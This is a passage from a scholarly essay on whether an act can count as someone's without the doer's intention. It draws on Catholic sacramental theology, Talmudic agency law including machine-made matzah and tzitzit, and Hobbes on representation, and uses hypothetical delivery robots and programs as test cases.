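On what Marshner calls the strong thesis, a minister must positively intend to confer what the Church confers. Marshner rejects this because he thinks nobody can intend something they believe will not happen, so the thesis would invalidate every baptism by a minister who privately disbelieved in its effects. On the weak thesis, which he defends, the minister must intend to perform the rite and must not have a contrary intention. The minister's inner will then matters mainly because a contrary intention, such as a secret refusal, would invalidate the baptism. A priest who is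 merely bored or sceptical has no such intention, so he baptises validly.

### Why both sides claimed Aquinas

Both sides appealed to Aquinas's answer to the objection that nobody can know a minister's intention. He describes two opinions. According to the first, there is no sacrament unless the minister has a "mental intention", but Christ makes up for a missing intention for children, and faith and devotion do so for adults. Aquinas says this might be true of the forgiveness of sins but not of the *character*, the permanent mark that baptism leaves. He prefers the second opinion, that the Church's intention, expressed in the minister's words, is enough unless the minister or the recipient outwardly expresses the contrary.

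Catharinus's followers took this at face value. Juenin pointed out that the first opinion concerns whether there is a sacrament at all, so the second, which Aquinas offers as the better answer, should too. They also had support from Aquinas's earlier commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard medieval textbook, where he writes that baptism does not require a mental intention if the minister uses the Church's words and says nothing against them.

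Their opponents explained the passage in incompatible ways. Cardinal Cajetan thought that Aquinas was describing what recipients may safely assume, not what makes a sacrament valid. Francisco Suárez first took the passage to be about validity, though he admitted that it was obscure, then adopted Cajetan's reading because his first reading contradicted what he considered true doctrine. De Lugo thought that the passage was about validity, but that Aquinas was denying only the need for a special, explicit intention. Billot took it to mean that the minister need not personally believe in the sacrament. De Salvo, who agrees with the opponents about the doctrine, concedes that the two texts by themselves seem to favour Catharinus.

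Other passages favour the majority. Aquinas writes that a person who speaks the marriage vows without inward consent does not marry, and compares that person to someone who goes through baptism without the intention. He also says that a minister who means only to mock destroys the sacrament, "especially" if he shows the mockery outwardly, which suggests that hidden mockery destroys it too.

Billot claims that nobody in Aquinas's time had even a faint idea of external intention. De Salvo's history counts against this, because he finds early versions of the view in two twelfth-century theologians, Roland and Pulleyn. Aquinas could therefore have known the idea, but he never discussed a minister who is outwardly serious but secretly refuses to intend the act. His remarks on recipients' doubts and on mockery support opposite answers.

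### The boy, the actor and the liar

Three old stories seemed as if they might settle the question. In the first, the boy Athanasius baptised his playmates on the beach, and the bishop let the baptisms stand. Catharinus's followers stressed that the bishop had asked how Athanasius performed the rite, not what he privately meant. The other side answered that playing is different from pretending. Children are often serious about their games, and Athanasius left out the children who were already baptised, as someone who meant to baptise would. De Salvo points out that the account contains nothing about the boy's intention and may not be authentic.

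The actor who converted during a mock baptism on stage is a worse problem for Billot than for Catharinus. Billot allowed that the performers might have intended the rite, but his case against Catharinus used an actor as the obvious example of someone who does *not* intend it. He can consistently say that some actors intend the rite and others do not, but then calling the secret mocker an actor doesn't show what the mocker intends. The story does not help Catharinus much either, because his followers agreed that an internal intention was enough by itself and relied on outward seriousness only when that intention was missing.

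The third case comes from Augustine, who wrote that if someone's deceit in baptism later comes to light, nobody repeats the baptism. Catharinus's followers said that a minister who withholds his intention is certainly deceitful, so Augustine must have accepted such a minister's baptisms. Billot distinguishes pretending to intend the rite from pretending to believe in it, and thinks Augustine was writing only about the second. But Augustine wrote some eight centuries before theologians settled on the phrase "doing what the Church does", and he probably did not have this distinction in mind.

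### What Rome decided

In 1690 Pope Alexander VIII condemned the Belgian theologian Francis Farvacques's statement that a baptism is valid if the minister observes the whole outward rite but resolves in his heart not to intend what the Church does. This is almost exactly the case of the secret refuser. James Serry, a defender of Catharinus, suggested that the pope was condemning only baptisms performed openly as a joke. That is hard to believe, because the statement contrasts the minister's outward conduct with his inner resolve, and the Council of Trent had already dealt with joking baptisms.

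Benedict XIV, a later pope, commented that the decision had seriously weakened Catharinus's opinion, but he acknowledged that nobody had formally condemned it. If a minister turned out to have lacked an internal intention, Benedict advised repeating the sacrament conditionally when the matter was urgent and otherwise consulting Rome. A priest baptises conditionally ("if you are not baptised, I baptise you") when he is unsure whether the first baptism was valid. The theologian Augustin Lehmkuhl was less cautious about the case of a priest who had lost his faith, joined a forbidden society and gone on performing every rite exactly while inwardly refusing to do what the Church does. Lehmkuhl held that the priest's sacraments were void and that others should repeat them unconditionally.

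A Catholic minister could not act on Catharinus's view even if he found the arguments convincing. In 1679 Innocent XI ruled out following a merely probable opinion about what makes a sacrament valid when a safer course was available, and forming an internal intention is always safer. De Salvo concludes that the internal intention is necessary but that this is not a defined article of faith. He also says that no theologian still held Catharinus's view, but Hervé, in a footnote that Mirus translates, names two later defenders, including the Belgian theologian Edward Schillebeeckx.

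The Church of England introduced a new ordination service under Edward VI, around 1550, and its bishops used versions of it from then on. In 1896, two centuries after Farvacques, Leo XIII's *Apostolicae Curae* declared all these ordinations void for defects of form and intention. On intention, Leo wrote that the Church must judge it "in so far as it is externally manifested", but does not judge it as something inward. If someone seriously uses the correct matter and form, the Church presumes the right intention, but if people change the rite with the evident purpose of rejecting what the Church does, their intention is incompatible with the sacrament. Leo argued that the English reformers had done this by removing the references to sacrifice and to the priest's power to offer it.

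It is unclear whose intention Leo meant. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Apostolicae Curae* takes it to be the intention of the church that devised and chose the service. *Defect of Sacramental Intention* (*New Blackfriars*, 2001) takes it to be an internal intention that the Anglican ministers lacked. On the first reading, Leo was not talking about any bishop's private thoughts, and a bishop who sincerely wanted to ordain Catholic priests with the English service would still have failed.

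The English archbishops replied the next year in their *Answer to the Apostolic Letter of Pope Leo XIII on English Ordinations*. They agreed that intention should be looked for in what a church shows publicly, and went further than Leo. They wrote that it "cannot be right" for validity to depend on a priest's inner mind, since hardly anyone can know it, and that the will of the Church ought to be sufficient. They found that will in their church's formularies and in each new priest's promise to minister the sacraments of Christ. They objected to inferring the Church's will from what the reformers had left out, and warned that Leo's method would cast doubt on every sacrament except baptism.

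Leo and the archbishops agreed to judge by public evidence but reached opposite conclusions about the same service. Relying on documents instead of private thoughts let everyone examine the evidence, but they still had to interpret it.

The most recent official statement is *Gestis Verbisque* (2024), a note from the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. It says the minister's intention makes the sacrament "a truly human act, removed from any automatism", and protects it from personal whim. The note calls intention the inward and subjective element of a sacrament, but says it tends to show in following the prescribed rite. A serious change to the essential words therefore casts doubt on the minister's real intention. The note does not mention Catharinus, and it gives no way to detect a minister who inwardly refuses but performs the rite unchanged.

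### "We baptize you"

The doctrinal office had been dealing with the opposite problem, ministers who intended to baptise, as far as anyone could tell, but used the wrong words. In 2020 it ruled that a baptism is invalid if the minister says "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you". CBS News' *Like in Arizona, a Michigan deacon used one wrong word during baptisms* (2022) gives the Vatican's reason, that Christ, not the congregation, baptises, speaking as "I" through the minister. The objection is partly that the altered formula names the wrong principal.

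Matthew Hood, a priest in Detroit, had watched a video of his 1990 baptism and noticed that the deacon, Mark Springer, said "we". The ruling meant that Hood had never been baptised. Someone who is not baptised cannot receive the other sacraments, so he had not been confirmed or ordained either, although he had worked as a priest for three years. According to the Archdiocese of Detroit, he then received baptism, confirmation and the Eucharist, and became a deacon and then, on 17 August 2020, a priest.

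About 30 couples whom Hood had married had to make their vows again, CBS News reports. The people he had confirmed needed to complete their sacraments, according to the Catholic Review, and he worried about those he had anointed on their deathbeds, including his grandmother. Catholic News Agency's *Detroit man thought he was a priest* reports that the absolutions he had given in confession were also invalid. The baptisms he had performed were still valid, because baptism does not require a priest.

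Springer had performed nearly 800 baptisms between 1986 and 1999, and the archdiocese presumed them all invalid unless there was clear evidence that he had used the right words. By February 2022, according to CBS News, the results were:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Baptism found valid | About 200 |
| Person went through baptism and the other initiation sacraments again | 71 |
| Person was making arrangements to do so | 47 |
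| Person declined | 10 |
| Person had not responded | 455 |

Church officials had learned about Springer's wording in 1999 and told him to stop. The experts they consulted said the earlier baptisms were valid, so no one tried to correct them for two decades.

In Phoenix, another priest, Andres Arango, had used "we" since his ordination in 1995. A diocesan spokeswoman told NPR that she believed thousands of people were affected (Michigan Public, 2022). Religion News Service reported that it was unclear how many of them had since received a valid baptism. The 2024 note says that other priests have also discovered that their own baptisms, and so their ordinations, were invalid.

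The Archdiocese of Detroit reassured people that God has bound himself to the sacraments but "is not bound by" them, so those who came in good faith still received grace. This is close to the first opinion Aquinas described, and it has the limit he noticed. God may give grace to someone whose baptism failed, but under Catholic teaching that grace did not make Hood a priest, so he still had to be ordained.

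If Springer had used the right words but secretly refused to intend a baptism, the majority view implies the same chain of failures. But the video would have shown nothing wrong, and nobody would have found out unless Springer had admitted it.

### Moral certainty

The majority answers this worry with Billot's argument from moral certainty, that secret refusals are rare because they take effort and gain the minister nothing. Hervé adds that Catharinus's view would not make recipients much safer, because a minister malicious enough to withhold his intention could just as well secretly spoil the words or the materials.

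The "We baptize" cases support Hervé. Arango said the wrong word aloud, in front of families, for about 26 years before the diocese acted. Catharinus wanted recipients to have complete certainty, but even a rule based only on outward conduct cannot provide it if people do not notice what they hear.

Billot's claim that secret refusals are rare is harder to check. He cannot have counted them, because a successful secret refusal leaves no trace. His evidence is about motives, and it is fairly strong. A priest who has lost his faith may want to keep his salary and reputation, which gives him a reason to pretend to believe but no reason to withhold the intention to baptise. Marshner thinks almost the only person with a reason to withhold it would be someone who believes baptism works and wants it to fail, which he calls the mind of a demon. Judging by Lehmkuhl's priest, theologians could imagine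 a less extreme case, but it is still unusual.

The argument that conduct reveals intention is weaker when the doer stands to gain by pretending. Billot compares sacraments to marriages and contracts, but a swindler has a good reason to make a promise he does not mean, whereas someone performing a baptism has unusually little to gain by pretending.

Billot also assumes that the doer is a sane, conscious human being, whose outward acts normally come from an intention to do them and who has to make a special effort to act without meaning it. He can take this for granted because he is writing about priests. Given such a doer, a correct performance is good evidence of *which* intention he has, but not evidence that he can have intentions, since Billot has already assumed that. Showing that a doer has no motive to pretend does not prove that it intends to baptise, because a doer that could not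 intend anything would have no such motive either.

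## Can a doer with no intention carry out another's act?

The rabbis of the Talmud discussed several doers that could not form the intention an act required, including young children, a monkey and a trained elephant. The Talmud consists of the Mishnah, a collection of laws from about 200 CE, and the Gemara, a record of later rabbis' debates about those laws. Since the rabbis had a detailed law of agency, they could ask whether such a doer could be an agent and, if not, whether the act could take effect anyway.

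### The shaliach

A *shaliach* is someone whom a principal appoints to perform a legal act, such as betrothing a wife or delivering a divorce document. The basic rule is that a person's shaliach is like the person. *SBHC Summer Kollel*, a study sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, includes two of the rabbis' biblical arguments for agency. In Deuteronomy, a man who divorces his wife "sends her" out of his house, and the Hebrew verb has the same root as *shaliach*. In Exodus, God tells the whole assembly of Israel to slaughter the Passover lamb. Only one person in each group slaughters it, so his act must count as everyone's.

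A shaliach may have to use judgement. Farmers set aside part of their produce for the priests. The amount was not fixed, and a generous farmer gave a fortieth while a stingy one gave a sixtieth. A shaliach who does this for a farmer should give what he thinks that farmer would have given, or a fiftieth if he does not know. If he guesses wrong within that range, the gift is still valid. But he cannot take over a duty that the principal must perform with his own body, such as sitting in a festival booth, though he can build the booth for him.

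The Mishnah excludes three groups from most agency, which translators call the deaf-mute, the imbecile and the minor. The rabbis regarded all three as legally incapable, meaning that they lacked *da'at*, or understanding. These ancient legal categories are a poor guide to what people can do. The rabbis classed people who could neither hear nor speak with young children because they assumed that such people had no way to learn their obligations. According to an editor's note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Rosh Hashanah.3.10*, a deaf person who has learned sign language no longer belongs to the deaf-mute category.

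### Food on an elephant

On the Sabbath, observant Jews do not walk more than 2,000 cubits, about a kilometre, beyond their town. Someone who needs to go further in one direction can have food put at a spot near that boundary before the Sabbath begins. The spot then counts as his residence for the day, and he measures the 2,000 cubits from there. This arrangement is a kind of *eruv*, and the food is also called an *eruv*.

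Hadran's *Eruvin 31*, a page of Talmud with an English translation, contains the main rulings on who can place the food. If the owner sends it with a legally incapable person, or with someone who rejects the idea of an eruv, the eruv is not valid. It is valid if the owner has told a competent person to receive the food from the carrier and put it down. Similarly, if an elephant or a monkey carries the food to the right place, there is no eruv unless a competent person takes it from the animal. Anyone or anything can carry the food, as the ignorant courier carried his envelope, because the act that matters is setting it down.

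The rabbis saw two ways that sending food by elephant could go wrong. The elephant might wander off, so Rav Hisda said the owner must stand and watch until it reaches the other person. That person might then fail to take the food, and the owner would be too far away to see. Rav Yehiel answered that a shaliach (agent) is presumed to carry out his task, so the owner can trust the person to take it.

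Rav Nahman accepted this presumption only for rabbinic laws, such as the eruv. For laws from the Torah, he wanted proof that the shaliach had acted. Rav Sheshet applied the presumption to both. In the debate, as printed by AlHaTorah, Rav Sheshet pointed out that the Torah forbids eating the new year's grain until the priests have made a special offering, yet people far from Jerusalem could start eating at midday without waiting for news. He argued that they must have been trusting the priests as their agents. Rav Nahman replied that they were trusting the Temple court, which was not lazy, and that an ordinary shaliach might be. Rav Sheshet answered that people could rely on the court to finish by midday and on an ordinary shaliach to finish by the end of the day.

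The commentators base the presumption on what a shaliach has agreed to and what he knows. Rabbenu Hananel, in the eleventh century, says that because the man had agreed to receive the food, we presume he did. The Tosafot, a set of medieval commentaries mostly from France and Germany, report an opinion that even Rav Sheshet trusted a shaliach only when the principal would break the law by relying on him if he failed. A person who knows this has a reason to take care. Even an elephant that had always delivered the food would not have agreed to anything or known that anyone was relying on it.

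### Two explanations, and a delivery robot

The Gemara does not fully explain why an incapable person cannot set down the food for a boundary eruv. A hint comes from another ruling, which lets a minor collect food for the eruv that allows neighbours to carry things in a shared courtyard. Commentators have tried to explain why the boundary eruv is stricter.

Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, thought the question was one of legal capacity. According to Steinsaltz Center's *Eiruvin 31a-b* (2013), he saw the courtyard eruv as a formality, since the houses are joined anyway, while the boundary eruv creates a new residence. *Eiruvin 32a* (2013) explains that Rashi considered this a kind of acquisition, so people who cannot legally acquire things cannot make a boundary eruv. The Tosafot held instead that nobody has to acquire anything, because the eruv takes effect automatically once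 the food is in place and the owner intends it to serve. In their view, the only problem with an incapable person is that we cannot trust him to have put the food there.

Suppose a delivery robot puts the food in exactly the right place and sends back a photograph. On Rashi's explanation, there is no eruv, because the robot lacks legal capacity. A better robot would not help, and the owner would still need a competent person at the other end. On the Tosafot's explanation, the photograph is enough, because the owner has supplied the intention and needed the robot only to deliver the food.

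The ruling about animals slightly favours Rashi, because the elephant takes the food to the right place and there is still no eruv. The Tosafot could reply that the owner does not know the food got there, or that bringing food to a place is not the same as leaving it there.

A case about Temple money seems to support the idea that achieving the result the sender wanted can be enough. Someone who unknowingly spent consecrated money had to bring an offering. In Hadran's *Meilah 21*, a householder sends such money to a shop with an incapable person, who buys what he was told to buy. Under the Mishnah, the householder is liable. The rabbis of the Gemara object that this carrier cannot be a shaliach (agent), then offer two explanations for the householder's liability.

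Rabbi Elazar compared the carrier to a vat of olives. Olives can become ritually impure only after they have been wetted by liquid that the owner wants there. The rabbis treated juice that collects in a vat as intended by the owner, because it softens the olives for pressing. Juice that drips out of a basket does not count, because it is no use to him. The vat intends nothing, but its contents suit the owner's purpose. Rabbi Elazar thought that the errand likewise suits the householder and so counts as his. Rabbi Yohanan instead cited the elephant and the monkey, which cannot be agents. When they deliver food to the person waiting for it, the owner's errand has still been done.

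Under both explanations, the householder is responsible for an act without having had an agent, but only for what he asked for. If the carrier buys something else, the shopkeeper, not the householder, is liable for misusing the money. This provides the limit that was missing when a faulty program ordered forty pairs of shoes, since the owner's purpose covers only the one pair she wanted.

The householder's words determine what he asked for. If he says "bring it from the window" but privately means the chest, and a shaliach brings it from the window, the householder is liable. The rabbis held that "matters in the heart are not matters." Catharinus's followers took a similar view of a minister's secret refusal, but the rabbis' rule here concerns the principal rather than the person acting for him.

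### Can a supervisor supply the intention?

The Tosafot could let the owner supply the intention because the doer only has to deliver the eruv. Other acts must be done *lishmah*, "for its sake", meaning that the maker must have a particular purpose in mind. A scribe, for example, must write a divorce document for the divorce of one particular woman. Torah In Motion's *Points for Penmanship* gives the example of a man with two wives of the same name who has a document written, planning to decide afterwards which of them to divorce. The document is invalid because it was not written for one particular woman. For much the same reason, a priest who means to consecrate ten hosts out of eleven consecrates none.

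It is therefore surprising that, according to *Mishnayos Gittin Perek 2 Mishnah 5*, anyone may write a divorce document, even an incapable person. The rabbis of the Gemara, in a passage available from Sefaria, give three explanations:

- Rav Huna said that the Mishnah means a case where a competent adult stands over the writer and tells him to write it for this woman.
- Shmuel said that the incapable person writes only the standard wording. A competent person fills in the part that has to be lishmah, which includes the names and the date.
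- Rabbi Meir held that only the witnesses' signing has to be lishmah. According to Rav Nahman, he would even have accepted a document that the husband found in a rubbish heap, if the names happened to match and witnesses then signed it for this divorce.

Shmuel and Rabbi Meir avoid the problem by giving the incapable person only work that needs no intention. Rav Huna is the one who thinks that supervision can provide the intention. Rav Nahman objected that, if so, a gentile should be able to write the document with a Jew standing over him, and an early ruling disqualifies gentiles. Rav Huna answered that a gentile "acts based on his own will". The rabbis regarded a gentile as mentally competent, and that was the difficulty. He has purposes of his own, and may not adopt the supervisor's. (Rav Nahman later withdrew his objection, because the Mishnah bars gentiles only from delivering the document,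 but the Gemara keeps the point about a gentile's own will to explain the early ruling.)

So it is harder for a supervisor to instil the right intention in a doer who can form his own than in one who is less able to. Torah In Motion calls this ironic, but the argument makes sense. A competent scribe told to write for Rachel's divorce may really be practising his handwriting or thinking only of his fee. A child given the same instruction probably has no reason to write except the one the adult has just given him.

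The argument shows that the child is unlikely to have a competing purpose, but not that he has the right one. A doer with no mind at all would also lack competing purposes. Something else has to supply the intention, and medieval authorities disagreed about what. Dafyomi.co.il's *When Does It Help to Supervise a Cheresh, Lunatic or Child* summarises their views.

The Tosafot thought the supervisor helps the doer form an intention of his own. This works for a child, who has a little understanding, but usually not for someone who has none. Rabbenu Yonah, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, held that the supervisor's intention counts as the doer's if the act can be delegated. On his view, even someone with no understanding can write a divorce document under supervision. The Rashba, who reports this view, doubted it. He thought the act itself has to show its purpose. A divorce document has the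 couple's names on it, so the finished work shows what it is for, while someone kneading dough makes the same movements whatever the dough is for.

A machine would fail the Tosafot's test. It would pass Rabbenu Yonah's if he would treat a machine as he treats a person without understanding. Under the Rashba's test, the result would depend on the task. A machine that prints a divorce document with the right names would be more likely to pass than one that kneads dough.

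The rules for *delivering* a divorce document are stricter. An incapable person cannot do it even under supervision, because the person delivering it has to be a real shaliach. The rabbis' rule is that he must have understanding at the beginning and at the end, so the delivery is valid if a competent man receives the document, loses his mind and recovers before handing it over.

### Slaughter, and what an act can show

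The opening of the tractate on slaughter also contains a rule about supervision. According to Hadran's *Chullin 2*, everyone may slaughter an animal except the three incapable groups, "lest they ruin their slaughter", but if they do slaughter one while others watch, the meat is permitted. These onlookers check that the cut is correct. Unlike Rav Huna's supervisor, they do not have to tell the slaughterer what to intend.

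Rava concluded that slaughter needs no intention at all. In the Sefaria passage, he traces this view to Rabbi Natan, who discussed a man who throws a knife to stick it in a wall, but the knife cuts an animal's throat on the way. Valid slaughter needs a back-and-forth movement, so the rabbis add that the knife bounced off the wall and cut again on its return. Other sages rejected the slaughter, but Rabbi Natan accepted it, and the Gemara records a decision in his favour.

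A person must still act, however. In Sefaria's text of a later passage, slaughter is invalid if the knife falls on its own but valid if someone drops it, even if he did not mean to slaughter. The article *Shechita Without Intent* explains why the rabbis discussed both the incapable slaughterer and the thrown knife. The incapable slaughterer intends to cut but lacks understanding, while the knife-thrower has understanding but does not intend to cut. Slaughter can be valid in either case.

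The rabbis also held that the acts of incapable people can have legal effect but their thoughts cannot. If children hollow out a nutshell to measure sand, it becomes a vessel in law, but if they only decide to use a shell that way, it does not. Hadran's *Chullin 13* describes a child who takes fruit up to a roof hoping that dew will wet it. His hope alone does not count, but Rabbi Yohanan held that it does if he turns the fruit over, because turning it shows that he wants it wet. On his view, the law can recognise an intention shown by someone's actions even when it would ignore the same intention as a private thought.

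If an incapable person slaughters a bird or a wild animal while others are watching, then under Sefaria's text, whoever oversaw the slaughter must cover the blood with earth. If nobody was watching, there is no duty to cover it.

### Machine-made matzah

In the nineteenth century, these rulings raised practical questions about machines. On the first night of Passover, Jews must eat matzah, an unleavened bread, and Exodus tells them to "guard" it. Rashi took this to mean that people must make it with the commandment in mind, while Maimonides took it to mean only that they must take special care to stop the dough from rising. The *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard sixteenth-century law code, says that neither a gentile nor a legally incapable person may knead or bake this matzah, which fits Rashi's reading.

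In 1838 Isaac Singer invented a machine for rolling matzah dough in Ribeauvillé, France. *Machine Matzot* (Manning, 2018) follows its spread to Lemberg, now Lviv, where Rabbi Joseph Saul Nathanson approved its use. In 1859 opponents, including Rabbi Shlomo Kluger of Brody, published a collection of rulings called *Moda'ah L'Beit Yisrael* ("A Warning to the Jewish People"). Nathanson replied the same year with *Bitul Moda'ah* ("Nullifying the Warning").

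Much of the quarrel was about other things. Kluger worried that crumbs would stay in the machine and rise, that the machine would heat the dough, and that poor bakery workers would lose their income. He also opposed innovation in general. Nathanson complained that most of his opponents had never seen the machine.

The opponents argued that a machine has no understanding and does not work by human force. They reasoned that if a child cannot make this matzah, a machine cannot either. Nathanson answered that the machine did not work on its own, since people kneaded and baked the dough and even powered the rolling. Jewish Action's *The Machine Matzah Controversy* summarises the defence as the claim that the machine was a tool, like a rolling pin, so the intention of the Jew operating it was enough.

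The two sides could therefore have agreed about what intention was necessary, but they disagreed about who the doer was. If the machine makes the matzah, the doer is incapable of the necessary intention and the matzah is invalid. If the operator makes the matzah with the machine, the machine's lack of intention doesn't matter, just as an axe's doesn't for Aquinas. Nathanson had the stronger argument in 1859, because the rollers stopped when people stopped turning them.

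In the twentieth century, Rabbi Tzvi Pesach Frank defended machine-made matza in a way that depended less on human effort. Peninei Halakha's *The Fitness of Handmade and Machine-Made Matza for the Mitzva* reports his argument that a supervisor cannot supply the intention for gentiles or children while they knead, because they have minds, but that a machine has no mind, so its operator's intention is effective. This extends Rav Huna's reasoning about the gentile scribe.

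Frank's argument seems to conflict with the Tosafot's. The Tosafot thought supervision helps a child *because* he has some understanding, and does little for someone who has none. Frank thought a child has too much of a mind for a supervisor to help, and a machine has so little that the operator's intention can be enough. The two positions are compatible only if a machine is a tool, rather than something like a person with very little understanding. Frank can say this of a dough roller, but it would be harder to say of a machine that chooses what to make.

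The *Mishnah Berurah*, an influential commentary on the *Shulchan Aruch*, allows a gentile to bake matzah under a Jew's supervision if there is no alternative, but the supervisor must keep reminding him of the purpose, not just state it once at the beginning. Unlike the baker, a machine cannot become distracted, and those who permit machine matzah usually require only one declaration, when the machine starts.

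### The crank and the button

Jewish men wear fringes, or *tzitzit*, on four-cornered garments, and the threads have to be spun *lishmah*, for the sake of the obligation. The rabbis based this requirement on the biblical phrase "make for yourself". When spinning machines arrived, the earlier dispute over matzah began again over thread.

Raskin's *Machine-Made Tzitzis* compares two kinds of spinning machine. One has a crank or pedals and spins only while someone turns or pedals it. The whole process is clearly that person's work, so the threads are acceptable if a Jew operates the machine with the right intention. The other is electric and keeps spinning after someone presses a button. Some authorities reject its threads outright. Others accept them if a Jew starts the machine with the right intention every time, including after a power cut.

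Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Siman 10* separates two questions raised by the button. One is whether the spinning must be done by human force. The other is whether the right intention must last throughout the spinning or only be present at the start. The *Minchat Yitzchak*, a collection of rulings by a twentieth-century rabbi, is strict on both and so requires handmade fringes. Rabbi Kook, Frank and the Chazon Ish are lenient on both.

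The strict view relies on a Talmudic case about slaughter by water power, which Jewish Link describes. Only the first cut counts as the person's, because it comes directly from his action. The machine makes the later cuts, and they are invalid. If the same is true of matzah and fringes, only the first moment of work counts as the act of the person who presses the button. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef used this argument against electric matzah machines, though he allowed their matzah for the Passover meal when there was no alternative.

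The Chazon Ish (Rabbi Avraham Karelitz) answered that slaughter needs human force, while matzah only has to come from a process with the right purpose (lishmah). If someone begins the process explicitly lishmah, he argued, the rest continues as lishmah by default, even if nobody is acting or thinking about it. Jewish Link calls this "automatic pilot".

Karelitz's view resembles the Catholic idea of virtual intention, which lets a distracted priest baptise because his earlier decision still guides what he does. Karelitz extends intention much further, because the person who pressed the button could have gone home, leaving only the machine to carry out his decision. Of these rulings, his is the closest to the case of the woman who gives an instruction at bedtime and is asleep when her shoes are bought.

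A process is easiest to accept as an extension of the operator's act when it can go only one way. A spinning machine makes thread until it stops, so pressing the button settles everything it does. If a machine could still make any of several products after the button was pressed, the operator's purpose might not settle which one it made, and the process would seem less like a continuation of the operator's act.

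Even with simpler machines, some rabbis think that automation weakens the case. Peninei Halakha notes that older matzah machines needed more human input, while modern ones run "at the touch of a button", so there is more reason to worry that nobody did anything specific for the commandment. It still accepts the operator's or supervisor's intention as sufficient, but prefers handmade matzah for the Passover meal because the makers can keep the purpose in mind throughout. Leaders of the Chabad Hasidic movement took a similar position on fringes. Raskin reports that one leader had fringes made by machine for refugees in the First World War. A later leader accepted this as proof that such fringes are at least minimally valid, but pointed out that those machines needed more human intervention and there had been no other way to make enough fringes.

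Karelitz's own practice is less clear than his argument. Manning cites a report that Karelitz told his brother-in-law, who was giving his children machine matzah, that it was leavened. That would not contradict his view about intention, since he could have thought that a machine could make matzah for the right purpose and still have doubted that it kept the dough from rising.

### Sending a fire

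All these rulings concern acts that the principal wants to take effect. The rabbis applied different rules to harm. According to a Mishnah passage quoted in the Sefaria study sheet, someone who causes damage by sending a fire with an incapable person is exempt in human courts but liable before Heaven. If he sends the fire with a competent person, that person is liable.

This looks inconsistent with the rule that a person's shaliach (agent) is like the person, which should make the sender liable for what a competent carrier does. The rabbis answered that there is no agency for wrongdoing, because a carrier who is asked to do what God forbids should obey God. Dafyomi.co.il's *The Reason Why Ein Shali'ach l'Devar Aveirah* gives a later explanation, that the sender can say he expected the carrier to refuse. A sender could not say this about a small child, which helps explain why he is liable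 before Heaven when he sends a child, while the Tosafot consider him completely exempt when he sends an adult.

The rabbis also asked what happens when the thing acting for someone could not have refused. A thief is liable for a stolen animal in his courtyard, and some rabbis thought that a courtyard acquires things as its owner's agent. If so, the courtyard seems to be an agent for theft, despite the ban on agency for wrongdoing. Two rabbis explained why the owner is still liable. Ravina said that the ban applies only if the agent can himself be liable, and a courtyard cannot be. Rav Samma said that it applies only if the agent can choose whether to act, and a courtyard has no choice about what people put in it.

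Later authorities extended this to some human agents. One medieval commentary discusses a man who asks someone to fetch "my ox" from a neighbour's house, when the ox belongs to the neighbour. The messenger does not know he is stealing, so the commentary compares him to a courtyard and holds the sender liable. The *Nimukei Yosef*, another medieval commentary, says the same of a child too young to tell a nut from a stone.

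The seventeenth-century commentator known as the Shach rejected the comparison between a child and a courtyard because a person owns his courtyard but not the child he sends. He also argued that if a child were like a courtyard, the person who gave him the fire would have to pay in a human court, yet the Mishnah exempts that person. Jewish law also exempts children from paying for the damage they do, so if a child burns down a field on someone's instructions, its owner can sue neither the child nor the sender.

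## What do philosophers say makes one person's act another's?

The Shach's objection was about who owns the doer. The best-known philosophical account of acting for others is also about ownership, but in that account the principal owns the act.

Two examples help test this account and later ones. One is a bidder at an auction whose firm has told him to buy a painting for a client, for up to £5,000, but has not told him who the client is. The other is the program that bought the running shoes overnight, assuming for now that it intends nothing.

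### Authors and actors

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes notes that the Latin word *persona* meant an actor's mask and later came to mean anyone who speaks or acts for someone else, in court as well as on stage. He calls this representative the *actor*. If the person represented owns what the actor says and does, as someone owns goods, that person is the *author*. *Authority* is the right to do an act, and an actor has it when the person whose right it is has commissioned him.

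An actor who makes an agreement by authority binds the author as fully as if the author had made it himself, but only within the limits of the commission. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing his authority does so at his own risk. If the authority is fake, the author owes nothing, and the actor is bound instead, but only if the other party had agreed to rely on his word alone.

Hobbes applies this to wrongdoing too. If an actor has promised to obey the author, and the author orders him to break the law of nature, the author breaks it rather than the actor. The rabbis thought that a carrier in this position should obey God and refuse. Hobbes answers that refusing would also break the law of nature, which forbids breaking agreements. He assumes that a promise of obedience covers wicked commands, which the rabbis had no reason to accept.

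In the chapter, Hobbes allows an unusually wide range of people and things to be represented. An overseer can represent a bridge, and a rector can represent a church. A bridge cannot be an author, so it cannot authorise its overseer. Its owners or governors do that, which is why Hobbes thinks nobody could represent a bridge before there was a government. Guardians represent children and people who have lost their reason, on the authority of whoever has the right to govern them. Officials in the ancient world held property in the names of pagan gods. Hobbes says that "an idol is nothing", so the officials' authority came from the state.

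A principal therefore needs no will of its own. Fleming, in *Reply to Critics*, defends a theory of state responsibility based on this part of *Leviathan*. He compares the state to Robin Hood, who has no will apart from that of the actor playing him. An actor can still play Robin Hood badly, because an audience can judge whether the performance is plausible. On Fleming's reading, the state is a character and the sovereign supplies its will. *Leviathan Inc* disputes this kind of reading, arguing that the state becomes one person because each of its members actually authorises the sovereign, so the representation is not a fiction. On either reading, the representative has a will.

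Hobbes's account easily covers the bidder, whose commission comes from the client through the firm, because nothing in the chapter requires an actor to know the author's name. The program is harder to place, because Hobbes discusses principals that cannot will anything but no such actors. Every actor in the chapter is a person, human or divine. Still, his explanation of why the author is bound mentions only the author's right and the commission. The woman had the right to buy shoes and gave an instruction to buy them, so Hobbes explains well why the purchase might bind her. But he explains poorly how the program could be her actor, because there is no one to receive the commission, and it is no clearer how someone could license a program than how a bridge could license its overseer.

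### What turns a speech into an announcement

A commission is an arrangement between two people, but other people have to treat the resulting act as the principal's. Ludwig bases his account, which he first published in 2014, on rules that all of them accept. In chess, a piece of wood is a king because both players agree to use it as the rules say a king is used. A royal seal and a $20 bill work in a similar way. Ludwig says that such things have a *status function*, a function they can serve only if the people dealing with one another accept that they serve it. A *status role* is a status function that belongs to a person who accepts it and exercises it intentionally, such as a judge or a senator. (A prisoner of war has a special status as well, but his captors do not expect him to accept it. They enforce the rules by threatening him.)

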